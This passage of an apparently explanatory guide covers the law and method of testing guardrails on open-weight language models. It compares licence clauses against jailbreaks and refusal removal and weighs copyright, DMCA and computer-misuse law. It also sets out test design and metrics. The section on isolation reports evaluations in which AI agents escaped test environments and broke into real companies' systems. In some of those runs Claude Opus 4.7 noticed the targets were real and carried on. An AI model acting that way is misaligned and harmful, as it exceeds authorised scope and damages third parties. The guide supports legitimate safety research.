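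NVIDIA's clause ended the licence automatically, whereas Meta has to decide whether to terminate one. Because a failed jailbreak bypasses nothing, a tester would have lost the NVIDIA licence only when a jailbreak succeeded. Any further runs needed to confirm the result would then have been unlicensed.

By 24 October 2025, the NVIDIA licence had an exception under which it ended only if the user bypassed the guardrail "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". This is useful to a business that wants to replace NVIDIA's refusals with a filter better suited to its customers, but less useful to a researcher who needs to see how the model behaves with no such protection.

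NVIDIA gives no examples that settle whether a locked-down computer with a short list of authorised users is an adequate substitute. A tester could argue that it is, with some support from the definition of "Guardrail", which includes authentication mechanisms as well as safety guardrails. But the replacement must be "substantially similar" to what the user bypassed, and a password that limits who can use a model is different from a refusal that limits what the model will write.

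NVIDIA (2026) dropped the clause from its Open Model Agreement, released on 2 April 2026. The new agreement does not mention guardrails and no longer requires users to follow the company's Trustworthy AI terms. The licence is "irrevocable" and ends only if the user files a patent or copyright lawsuit over the model or its output. Users must still indemnify NVIDIA against third-party claims.

The new agreement covers works that NVIDIA releases under it, and its text does not replace the licence on older models, so a tester has to check which of the two similarly named documents comes with the model. The October 2025 text also lets NVIDIA update the old licence to comply with legal and regulatory requirements, and users must accept the new version or stop using the model.

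### RAIL licences and exceptions for research

Klyman found that developers of open models often reuse the standard list of forbidden uses in RAIL licences. BigScience, BigCode and Databricks, for example, had nearly identical restrictions. If the list does not mention circumvention, the licence may allow a security tester to remove a model's refusals but still forbid the content the altered model produces.

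Clear exceptions for research are uncommon. Klyman cites a review of seven major developers with acceptable use policies, none of which gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. The review is more than two years old and covered developers' policies generally, including those for hosted models. After the review, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately against research.

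Ai2's guidelines contain the clearest exception among the texts compared here. They "do not restrict" use of its models "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", so their bans, including those on violent content and malicious code, do not apply to such work. The word "sole" could exclude mixed projects. A study that also serves as a security check for a paying client has a commercial purpose, and a company's response to a break-in may not be scientific research.

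The Gemma policy's exception for content with scientific or educational purposes applies only to its ban on sexually explicit material. The policy has no such exception for jailbreaks, malware or instructions for making illegal substances.

Researchers whose use of Llama is forbidden or unclear can send Meta a detailed request, and Meta considers each one individually. This helps teams that have time to wait, but it gives Meta a say over who may test its product. Meta's page does not mention a deadline or any grounds for refusal. Researchers would not need to ask under the free software principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose.

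### Four research steps under each licence

Suppose a university team studying a model's refusals wants to (a) send the model test prompts, including jailbreaks, (b) inspect its internal computations, (c) disable the refusals on a private machine and (d) publish the altered weights. The table gives the most natural reading of each licence for each step, assuming the work is otherwise lawful. "Forbidden in effect" means the step ends the licence.

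| Licence or policy | (a) Test prompts | (b) Inspect internals | (c) Disable refusals privately | (d) Publish altered weights | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, Apache 2.0, Kimi K3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, with the required notices | "without restriction" in MIT and Kimi K3; no banned uses in Apache 2.0 |
| NVIDIA, April 2026 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, with a copy of the licence | "irrevocable" grant; no guardrail clause |
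| Research-only or non-commercial | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the licence permits changes | Unclear; depends on who may receive copies | The definition of permitted purposes |
| RAIL | Unclear | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear; restrictions may carry over | The list of forbidden uses |
| Ai2 guidelines | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | "sole purpose of scientific research and development" |
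| Llama 4 | Jailbreaks forbidden; direct requests unclear | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | "circumvent or remove"; "facilitate any action" |
| Gemma before version 4 | Jailbreaks forbidden; direct requests unclear | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear | "safety filters"; "intentionally drive" |
| Thinking Machines Lab, July 2026 | Unclear | Allowed | Probably allowed | Unclear | The link to prohibited conduct or content |
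| NVIDIA, April 2025 | Forbidden in effect if a jailbreak works | Allowed | Forbidden in effect | Forbidden in effect | "automatically terminate" |
| NVIDIA, October 2025 | Unclear | Allowed | Unclear | Forbidden in effect without a replacement guardrail | "substantially similar Guardrail" |

Step (b) is the safest under every licence, because none of them restricts reading a model's internal values. A tester can record those values while the model processes a harmful request, before it generates any answer. If the team alters the values during the run to stop the model from refusing, this disables the guardrail even though the weights don't change, so the team should treat it like step (c).

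Publishing the altered model, step (d), raises problems that private work does not. Ai2's exception covers the team's own research, but people who download the model may have other purposes. Thinking Machines Lab forbids users to "assist, permit, or enable" others to break its rules, and publishing a model without refusals could do that. Its policy also does not grant the right to distribute the weights, so the team would need to find that right in the model's licence.

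Some teams could publish their findings, including how much the refusals weakened and the model's exact version, and keep the altered weights private. This avoids the redistribution terms, but it does not cure a breach at step (c), and other researchers would have to repeat the removal to check the result.

### When the result itself breaks the rules

Acceptable use policies put testers in a difficult position because the evidence that a guardrail failed is often content the policies forbid. Suppose a team tests whether a model will write malicious code. The team produces nothing objectionable if the model refuses, but if it complies, the team has generated malicious code, which Meta bans under item 1(g) of the Llama 4 policy. The team therefore cannot know beforehand whether the test will break the policy.

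Even without the anti-circumvention clause, the ban on content would still apply to a direct request that uses no jailbreak. Klyman describes such policies as blanket bans because they make no exception for cases where producing the forbidden content would probably do more good than harm.

There are reasonable arguments for a more lenient reading, though they don't change the wording. The Llama 4 policy gives users a way to report "risky content generated by the model", which would be of little use if Meta expected nobody to produce any, but this doesn't give users permission to seek out such content. A policy against misuse is also more plausibly aimed at people who want the harmful content than at people who record a failure and delete the output.

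Teams can design tests that reduce the conflict. Klyman notes that content restrictions generally apply to generating material and not to classifying it, so a model can assess an existing harmful text without breaking most policies. This helps teams study what a model recognises as harmful, but not whether it refuses harmful requests. To study refusals, a team can sometimes use requests that the model tends to reject even though the answers would be harmless. The results support a narrower conclusion, because a model's safeguards may be stronger for its most dangerous knowledge than for trivial matters.

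The Llama 4 and Thinking Machines Lab policies both prohibit creating malicious code, which also restricts some defensive security work. Neither bans explaining code that an attacker has already written, so the kind of log analysis that Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 would probably be acceptable under both. A defender who asks the model to write a working attack to test a fix is creating malicious code, whatever the motive. Ai2's exception might cover a university laboratory doing that work, but not a company's security staff.

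### Why developers include these clauses

Developers say they restrict how their models are used to prevent misuse. Meta, for example, describes the Llama licence as a balance between open access and protections against potential misuse. Klyman, who compared 127 kinds of restriction in the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024, argues that developers choose their restrictions mostly to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks.

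Klyman's figures give that view some support. More than 40 of the 127 restrictions covered content that may be illegal, for which a developer might fear liability. Twenty-six policies explicitly banned false information, while 21 explicitly banned child abuse and other harm to children. Klyman takes this as a sign that some companies respond more to political pressure than to the severity of the harm. That inference is shaky, because all 30 policies also banned illegal content in general, which includes child abuse material.

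Developers of open models in his sample prohibited 24.5 uses on average, compared with 20 for developers of closed models. One explanation he offers is that a long list puts little burden on an open developer, because it often cannot enforce the rules against individuals. He also warns that the comparison may be biased, because many open developers have no policy and are left out of the average.

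Anti-circumvention clauses have a more specific purpose, which is to protect the model's safety training. Developers often train a model to refuse what its policy forbids, and Klyman observes that the harms Meta trained Llama 2 to avoid correspond to those in its acceptable use policy. Banning the removal of refusals makes sense for a model that other companies will build into products, because a company that removes them exposes its customers to output the model would have refused to produce. NVIDIA's October 2025 exception fits this concern, since a replacement guardrail would also protect those customers. The same reasoning gives little support to banning private tests, where the altered model has no customers.

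Developers also have reasons to leave restrictions out. Klyman suggests that some makers of research models omit them to avoid deterring safety testing, and that cautious corporate lawyers may steer their clients towards models without them. Competition seems to have influenced Meta. According to Saini, it released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 while trying to win developers back from rivals such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. NVIDIA does not explain in its 2026 agreement why it dropped its guardrail clause.

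A team that only needs some capable open-weight model can now choose one whose licence permits all four steps. But a team that wants to study Llama 4 itself, perhaps because a local hospital already uses it, needs Meta's permission for the jailbreaks and guardrail removal, or has to limit itself to work that the policy allows.

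## Whether a licence can be enforced, and which laws apply regardless

A developer would probably struggle to enforce an anti-circumvention clause in a US court, because the developer may have no copyright in the weights and a contract claim would also face difficulties. Criminal law applies to testers whatever the licence says. Testing a downloaded model on one's own computer is rarely a crime unless the output itself is illegal to make. Testing someone else's server without permission can be a crime in the United States and the United Kingdom.

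### What a developer has to prove

Suppose Meta learns that a university has removed the refusals from its copy of Llama 4, which Meta's policy forbids. To win in court, Meta would need to establish:

1. **A right.** This is either a copyright in the weights, which the university infringed by going beyond the licence, or a valid contract that the university accepted.
2. **A breach.** Someone at the university did what the clause forbids.
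3. **A remedy.** There is something useful for the court to order, such as damages or an injunction.

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) conclude that many open-weight licences with "responsible AI" restrictions are probably unenforceable under US law. At the time, they knew of no developer that had gone to court over such terms, even where the misuse was plain, so their conclusions are predictions based on cases about software, websites and databases.

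### Copyright in the weights

Copyright is the more powerful right because it binds even people who never agreed to the licence, but it is doubtful that weights qualify. US Copyright Office guidance from March 2023 requires a human to have exercised creative control over the work. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to weights, because people choose the training data and the method but an automated process sets the billions of numbers. US copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

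A developer would probably struggle to argue that the weights are a compilation of its training data, because most developers collect that data automatically from the internet and do not own it, and the United States has no separate right in databases. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs the model, but this helps the developer very little because a user can run the same weights with other software.

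The best argument that copyright protects model weights is an analogy with ordinary programs. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), a US appeals court held that copying object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, infringes copyright even though people cannot read it. Someone who downloads weights also copies the whole file. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, while weights have no such original. Their answer is harder to apply to refusals than to the rest of a model, because developers decide what a model should refuse and train it accordingly. But a decision that a model should refuse to help with bombs is an idea, and copyright does not protect ideas.

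A later ruling, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, supports part of their case. On 18 March 2025, the US appeals court for the District of Columbia held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. The owner of the picture in dispute had named a machine as its only author, so the court did not have to decide how much human control is enough, which is the main question about weights.

The answer may differ in other countries. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who have raised similar doubts under Canadian and EU law. But the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 grants copyright in some computer-generated works that have no human author, so the argument from human authorship is weaker there.

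The threat to terminate a licence is much weaker if copyright does not cover the weights. A licence is permission to do something that the owner could otherwise forbid. If nobody owns the weights, a user whose licence has ended can keep using them unless a contract forbids it. This would have weakened the automatic termination clause in NVIDIA's licence of April 2025.

Even if a court found copyright in the weights, not every breach of the licence would infringe it. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that breaching a software licence is infringement only if the breached term is connected to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or adapting the work. Removing refusals might qualify because it adapts the weights, but an infringement claim over a jailbreak prompt would be much harder to make because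 the prompt doesn't change them.

### Contract without copyright

A contract binds only the people who made it, so the developer first has to show that the tester accepted the terms. Most US courts require only that a website gave reasonable notice of its terms. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official repository has to click to accept Llama's terms, so a tester who got it there would find it hard to deny that there was a contract.

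People often re-upload models with the licence changed or missing. Henderson and Lemley found Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on a third party's page that showed no terms at all. A person who gets a model that way may not have agreed to any terms. Similarly, a federal court in California held in January 2024 that Meta's terms did not stop Bright Data, a data company, from collecting public information from Facebook and Instagram without logging in.

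The next obstacle is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contracts are a matter of state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law rights equivalent to copyright. US appeals courts disagree about what this means for contracts:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, because it binds only those who agree to it. Many courts follow this approach, and under it almost any licence term survives.
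- In *Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit held the opposite about terms of service that tried to control copying. Genius, a lyrics website, did not own the songs it transcribed. It sued Google for breach of contract over copied transcriptions and lost, because its claim amounted to a copyright claim under another name.

A California trial judge, William Alsup, went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* on 9 May 2024. He found that the social network X's terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law by creating a private copyright system to rival the one Congress had enacted. He distinguished these mass terms from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties. Henderson and Lemley think this reasoning could decide AI cases if other courts adopt it, but it is the opinion of one trial judge.

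Under these cases, a clause protecting guardrails might be harder to enforce against someone who removes them by changing the weights than against someone who uses jailbreak prompts. A ban on changing the weights resembles the copyright owner's right to control adaptations, so courts that follow the Second Circuit's reasoning might refuse to enforce it. A ban on jailbreak prompts restricts how someone uses the model, which is further from copyright, so courts are more likely to enforce it. This result is odd because removing the guardrails leaves behind an altered model that others could misuse.

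Henderson and Lemley allow that some narrow "responsible use" terms might be enforceable, and they direct their harshest criticism at terms that stop users from building competing models. They say only that the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, is "perhaps" among the courts willing to override contracts. Meta's Llama 4 licence names California law and California courts, so their prediction that courts will override such terms is least certain for one of the best-known clauses. A team that negotiates an individual research agreement with a developer should assume that a court would enforce it.

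### Breach and remedy

A private test on a local machine leaves no record with the developer. The developer will usually learn of a breach from the researchers' own published paper, which then serves as evidence against them. An attacker who publishes nothing is far harder to catch. Even with a published paper, the two sides could argue over the licence's wording, especially if it mentions only "filters" or allows a replacement guardrail.

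A developer that proves a breach may still recover little, because contract damages normally compensate for loss, and a private test of a free model causes little measurable loss. A court might more readily order the team to delete the altered weights, as Meta's licence requires after termination. The team risks more if it publishes the model, because the developer could then point to harm done with it and rely on any promise by the team to cover the developer's legal costs.

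Henderson and Lemley think developers have not sued mainly because they doubt they would win. They do not believe cost explains it, because some of these developers are among the largest companies in the world. Their view is plausible, though a company might also hesitate to be seen suing people who found a flaw in its product.

### Honest researchers, attackers and redistributors

Critics argue that anti-circumvention clauses deter honest researchers but not attackers. Even a clause that no court would enforce can deter researchers, because a university's lawyers do not want the university to be the test case.

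Some evidence supports both halves of this argument. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, used to warn in its terms that it would "come find" users whose copyright infringement cost it money. Researchers studying whether such models reproduce copyrighted images complained that the warning had a chilling effect, and the company later removed it. In September 2024 OpenAI threatened to ban users who tried to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning. Both examples come from hosted services, where the company can close an account at once, so they may overstate how much a clause deters people who already have the weights.

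Licences have done little to stop abusers. The terms of Stable Diffusion and similar image models would prohibit non-consensual intimate images, yet many people have used the models to make them, and by late 2024 no developer had sued. The lawsuit that Henderson and Lemley report came instead from the San Francisco City Attorney, who in August 2024 sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make such images. The suit was brought under a California statute on unfair business practices.

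Defenders can reply that the clauses mainly target people who distribute altered models, and that a licence gives the developer grounds to have those models taken down. Meta tried something similar in March 2023, when it sent takedown requests to unofficial repositories hosting its first Llama model. It eventually gave up, as the model spread and recipients contested the requests.

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law of 1998, a copyright owner notifies the host, and the host removes the file to protect itself from liability. If the person who posted the file formally objects, the host can restore it after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. A developer who wants to keep a model offline after an objection must therefore go to court with a doubtful copyright.

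Takedown requests can still work against people who do not object. A hosting platform can remove a model under its own rules without deciding whether the licence is enforceable. A company that accepted the licence and sells an altered model under its own name is easy to find and has money to lose. But the licence does not bind someone who downloaded the altered copy from somebody else and never dealt with the developer.

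Legislation can strengthen licence terms. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 obliges certain providers to put hidden marks in AI-generated content and to require their licensees to keep the marking function working. A provider that learns a licensee has removed this function must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The duty does not extend to a model's refusals.

The need for takedowns is a fair reason to restrict publishing altered weights, but it does not justify a ban on private testing, because unpublished weights do not need to be taken down. A developer could exempt private research from the clause and still have grounds to act against anyone who redistributes the weights.

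### Section 1201 and trained refusals

Researchers also have to consider Section 1201 of the DMCA, a US rule that applies even without a licence. It generally forbids bypassing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work (U.S. Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Rulemaking*, 2024). Congress wanted to support copyright owners who use digital locks, such as encryption on a film disc, to prevent piracy. A trained refusal in freely downloaded weights fits this rule poorly for several reasons.

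The law against bypassing digital locks applies only if the lock protects a copyrighted work. If the weights have no copyright, the developer has to point to something else that does, such as the software supplied with them.

The lock must also control access to that work. Under the statute, it does so if people need to apply information or a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. Someone who has downloaded a model can already run it and read or copy every number in it. When the model refuses a request, it withholds only an answer it has not yet written, and the developer probably has no copyright in that answer either.

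*Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004) is a close parallel. The case concerned a routine that stopped a printer from working with rival cartridges. Lexmark argued the routine controlled access to the printer's software. The Sixth Circuit disagreed, because anyone who bought the printer could read the software directly from its memory.

The copyright in text that a model memorised in training, such as pages of a novel, would belong to the novelist or publisher. A developer might respond that some refusals protect this text, and a jailbreak that extracted it would arguably reach a protected work, but the developer would usually have trained the refusal without the copyright owner's authority. Henderson and Lemley also expect the DMCA's anti-circumvention rules to be of little help to model creators.

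Encryption on a weights file or a login page on the download controls access to the model. Someone who bypasses this kind of protection takes a greater legal risk than someone who obtains the model properly and then jailbreaks it.

### The 2024 refusal and the 2027 rulemaking

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office, can exempt certain uses of certain kinds of work from section 1201's ban on circumvention. One current exemption covers good-faith security research on computer programs. The researcher must work on a lawfully acquired device or have permission from the owner or operator of the computer, and must take care to avoid harm. The findings must serve mainly to improve security or safety. The exemption does not lift section 1201's separate ban on supplying tools for circumvention.

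In 2024 the Office considered a further exemption for good-faith research into the trustworthiness of AI. According to IP Update's *Final Rule on DMCA Grants Circumvention Exemptions*, the proposal's supporters wanted researchers to be able to probe models for bias and discrimination. The existing exemption might not cover such work, because a biased answer is not obviously a security flaw.

The Office recommended against the new exemption on 18 October 2024. According to IP Update's summary, its main reason was that the supporters' problems came from the third parties that control AI platforms. An exemption from section 1201 would not stop a provider from suspending a researcher's account. The Office called section 1201 "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies" (quoted in Ritti, 2024, *US Copyright Office adds three classes of temporary exemptions*).

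The U.S. Copyright Office stressed that its refusals are not judgments on the activity's merits. Applicants must prove that section 1201 itself is hindering lawful uses or is likely to, and those who fail can apply again in the next round with more evidence. The Office added that Congress or another agency might take up the larger questions.

The refusal to grant an exemption did not make guardrail testing illegal. It is still an open question whether section 1201 applies to a particular test, but it probably does not apply to jailbreaking local weights. The lack of an exemption matters more to people who test hosted models, because a login can be a real access control.

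In the rulemaking now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, which will go through the full process. The Office announced this on 28 October 2026, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. If the Librarian agrees, the security research exemption should continue from October 2027 to October 2030.

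The Office has grouped proposals for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. The deadline for new proposals passed on 24 August 2026, so a subject outside those classes will have to wait for the next three-year cycle. AI researchers who want a say can check the notice to see whether the classes cover their subject. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due by 22 March 2027.

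### One's own computer and someone else's server

Laws against hacking depend on permission to use a computer. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 creates a similar offence of unauthorised access to programs or data. A tester who runs a downloaded model on their own computer needs nobody else's permission to use that computer, even if they break the model's licence, because the developer has no authority over the machine. Henderson and Lemley expect the US Act to be of little use to model creators.

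A hosted model runs on the provider's computer, so a jailbreak could count as hacking if it goes beyond the customer's permission to send prompts. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they merely use permitted access for an improper purpose. On that reasoning, an ordinary prompt is hard to treat as hacking, even if it breaks the provider's terms. The legal risk is much greater if the prompt exposes another customer's data or makes the provider's server run commands. Someone who returns under a false name after a ban also has a weak claim to permission.

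On 19 May 2022, the Justice Department announced a policy that gives US researchers some protection. It directs federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as access solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the findings used primarily to promote security or safety. The definition is close to the one in the section 1201 exemption, and it is similarly unclear whether it covers tests for bias or offensive content.

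The policy is one department's promise about how it will use its discretion. The department can change it, and it does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing. Researchers seldom need the policy when they test a local copy, but they rely on the department's goodwill when they test a server without its owner's agreement.

Working locally still carries some risk under these laws. Section 3A of the UK Act, added in 2006, makes it an offence to create a program intending it to be used for computer misuse, or to supply one believing that such use is likely. A team that gets a model to write working attack code and publishes the code could have to explain what it believed readers would do with it.

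A model that can browse the internet and run commands may also reach other people's computers during a test, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The US and UK offences require intent or knowledge, so prosecuting someone for an accident would be difficult. A tester who has seen a model try to escape and keeps testing without better containment has a weaker excuse. The owner of the damaged computer may be able to sue in either case.

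### Computer misuse reform in the UK

British security researchers have long complained that the 1990 Act could make them criminals, because their work sometimes requires unauthorised access. In December 2025 the security minister said the government was looking at a "statutory defence" for people who find and report vulnerabilities. Computer Weekly quotes him as saying it would protect them from prosecution if they met certain safeguards.

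Progress since then has been slow. At a House of Commons committee on 24 February 2026, the opposition proposed requiring ministers to review the need for such a defence within 12 months of another bill becoming law, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026). On 13 May 2026 the government announced that it would include reform of the Act in a new National Security Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. Until Parliament passes the reform and it takes effect, researchers remain subject to the existing offence.

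The new defence may also disappoint researchers. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government on cyber policy, told The Record that they had hoped for a safe harbour for good-faith work but that the proposal was "much narrower".

Portugal already has a defence of this kind. Its Decree-Law 125/2025 protects researchers who act only to find vulnerabilities and report them immediately. They must not install malware or do other harm, and they have 10 days after the problem is fixed to delete any data they obtained, according to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026). CyberUp, which campaigns for reform of the UK law, lists Portugal and seven other places where researchers have legal protection, including the United States. However, the US Justice Department's policy gives researchers less certainty than a defence written into law.

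These reforms are mainly for people who test systems that belong to others. A team that jailbreaks an open-weight model on its own machines would gain little from them, except perhaps when it tests whether a flaw found in the local copy also affects a hosted service.

### Output that is illegal to create

No licence or research purpose makes it legally safe to generate sexual images of children. In the UK, it is already an offence under the Protection of Children Act 1978 to make, possess or distribute AI-generated images of this kind, according to the government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Anyone who tests whether an image model will produce one therefore commits an offence if the guardrail fails, even if they delete the image afterwards.

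US federal law has a similar effect. Since the PROTECT Act of 2003, it has covered computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from those of a real child, and it has no general exemption for AI testing. Henderson and Lemley cite press reports from October 2024 of criminal cases over AI-generated images.

The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends the law on child sexual abuse images to the models that produce them. It makes it an offence throughout the UK to adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a model optimised to create such images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The government says the offence does not target AI developers whose models other people misuse. But a researcher who trained an open image model on such material to test how easily its protections fail could commit the offence even without generating any images.

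This area of law also matters to people who test text models. Section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 makes it an offence to possess any item containing advice or guidance about abusing children sexually. A saved answer from a jailbroken chatbot could be such an item. The 2026 Act widens the offence to include guidance on making AI-generated abuse images.

The law allows more research on other subjects. Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or record information likely to be useful to a terrorist, which could include a model's instructions for making a bomb. Having a reasonable excuse is a defence, and a 2019 amendment to the Act lists academic research as one. A commercial testing firm would have to argue that its work is also a reasonable excuse.

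### Authorised testing of image models

The ban on abuse images stops developers from testing whether their safeguards work. According to CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025), criminal liability had prevented UK developers from doing this testing. The scale of the abuse makes this gap in testing serious. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity legally permitted to search for such material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025.

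The UK government proposed letting selected organisations do the testing. Hanson (2025), then a Home Office minister, set out a "technology testing defence" in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* on 12 November 2025. The proposal covered child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. CARE expected the authorised testers to include both technology companies and child protection charities.

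Parliament included the defence in the 2026 Act. The UK government describes it as a power for the Secretary of State to permit relevant organisations to possess image generators for an appropriate purpose, such as finding out what the models can do. An organisation that tests in good faith is therefore protected only once the minister has used that power and the organisation falls within the terms.

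The start date also needs checking. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a law firm article, says that the Act became law on 29 April 2026 and would take effect on 29 June. Dave (2026), writing for schools, says that its provisions will begin on staggered dates set by the government. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) supports Dave's account at least in part, since section 244 was in force from the day the Act became law, so there is no single start date for the whole Act. A research team should not handle this category of material until a lawyer has confirmed that the defence is in force, that the minister has authorised the organisation, and that the authorisation covers the planned test.

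This approach is close to Henderson and Lemley's recommendation that legislation, rather than licence terms, separate good uses of AI from bad ones. It protects authorised testers more firmly than a developer's permission could, because a developer cannot waive the criminal law. It also excludes independent researchers who download a model without asking anyone, which is justified for this material. Each time a guardrail fails, the test produces an illegal image that may show a real child's likeness, so few people should run these tests.

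## Setting up a guardrail test and measuring the result

In a defensible guardrail test, the tester writes down beforehand what question the test should answer, and endangers nobody outside the test. The result depends heavily on the grader, the person or program that decides whether each answer counts as a failure. In one 2026 experiment, the same jailbreak method had a success rate of 96.0% with one automated grader and 2.7% with another.

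### Writing the plan

One confirmed failure shows that a guardrail can fail. To measure how often it fails, the tester needs a defined set of requests and a rule for judging the answers. To show that one model is safer than another, the tester also has to test both models the same way. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons do not meet this standard because researchers count successful attacks without first defining what they are measuring.

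One recommendation is to write a threat model that covers what counts as success, which harmful goals are of interest, and what resources and information the attacker has. For an open-weight model, the description of the attacker should specify whether they can only type prompts or can also edit the weights. A curious teenager with a laptop and a funded group that can retrain the model are different threats, so testing against one gives little information about the other.

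The plan should also set the authorised scope, meaning the exact model files, machines, accounts and kinds of technique that the tester may use. Any request whose answer would be illegal to create is out of scope, and so are other people's systems unless their owners agree. A guardrail test doesn't need a live target. To check whether a model will write working attack code, for example, the tester can run the code on a machine built for that purpose.

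### Checking that the test machine is isolated

A model that only produces text cannot reach another computer by itself. Isolation becomes critical when the tester lets the model run commands or use other tools.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened when a test environment was less isolated than the people running it believed. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. In six of them, Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. These runs tested hacking skill rather than guardrails, by having the model find information hidden on a fictional network. A guardrail test that gives a model the same tools needs the same containment.

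According to the prompt, the models had no internet access. The machines did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, and neither company knew. In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials from the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

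The earliest incident happened in April, three months before the review. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

The Claude models reached the internet through a connection that somebody had left open, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also thinks a prompt that clearly listed the systems in scope might have kept the models off the internet.

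A tester cannot rely on the model to notice the mistake and stop in time. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real but carried on. The research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. In SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck says that test networks should refuse outbound connections by default and log every attempt. Before running the model, a small team can at least try to reach the internet from the test machine, and repeat this check whenever the set-up changes.

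Anthropic ran these tests without its usual filters and monitoring, although the models kept their safety training. It says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. A local tester also has no such filters and can rely only on the isolation of the machine.

### Storing the answers and protecting the people who read them

The tester should keep any harmful answers in encrypted storage, limit access to named people and set a date for deletion. But if the answers are deleted too early, nobody can check the result. Chouldechova and colleagues found that errors in published success rates often cannot be corrected unless the researchers kept very detailed records. The tester can reasonably publish the scores and keep the full answers restricted until someone else has checked the grading.

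Testers can also reduce the danger through their choice of requests. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that publishing a model's answers would not spread dangerous new information.

Using a hosted model as the grader sends the answers off the isolated machine and can get the tester's account suspended. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that submitting harmful material to hosted models for grading frequently led to suspensions. Souly and colleagues offer a small grader that avoids both problems by running on a single local graphics processor.

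Somebody usually has to read the answers from a software test, even though an ethics board may see it as research without human participants. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) advise in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that any formal labelling project should document which review requirements apply and protect the labellers from unnecessary exposure. The plan given to the board can state who will read the material, how much they will see and how they can withdraw.

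### Four things to measure

The most common figure in jailbreak research is the attack success rate, usually the share of harmful requests for which the tester got at least one answer that the grader counted as a success. Testers can learn little from this rate alone about how useful the answers are or what else has changed in the model, so a full test includes four measurements.

| Measurement | What the tester records | What to compare it with |
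|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | Share of harmful requests that the model answers | The same requests without the jailbreak or the change to the weights |
| Usefulness of the answers | How specific, convincing or correct they are | The model's answers when nothing makes it refuse |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Share of harmless requests that the model declines | The original model, on the same requests |
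| Loss of general ability | Fall in scores on ordinary tests | The original model's scores |

The tester also needs harmless requests, preferably on the same subjects as the harmful ones, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful requests and still be useless. Frequent refusals of legitimate requests can hinder defenders, as happened when hosted models rejected Hugging Face's forensic work.

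General ability matters most when the tester has changed the weights, because the edit may damage the rest of the model, but a jailbreak can also make the answers worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures this as the fraction of the model's normal usefulness that disappears:

(normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

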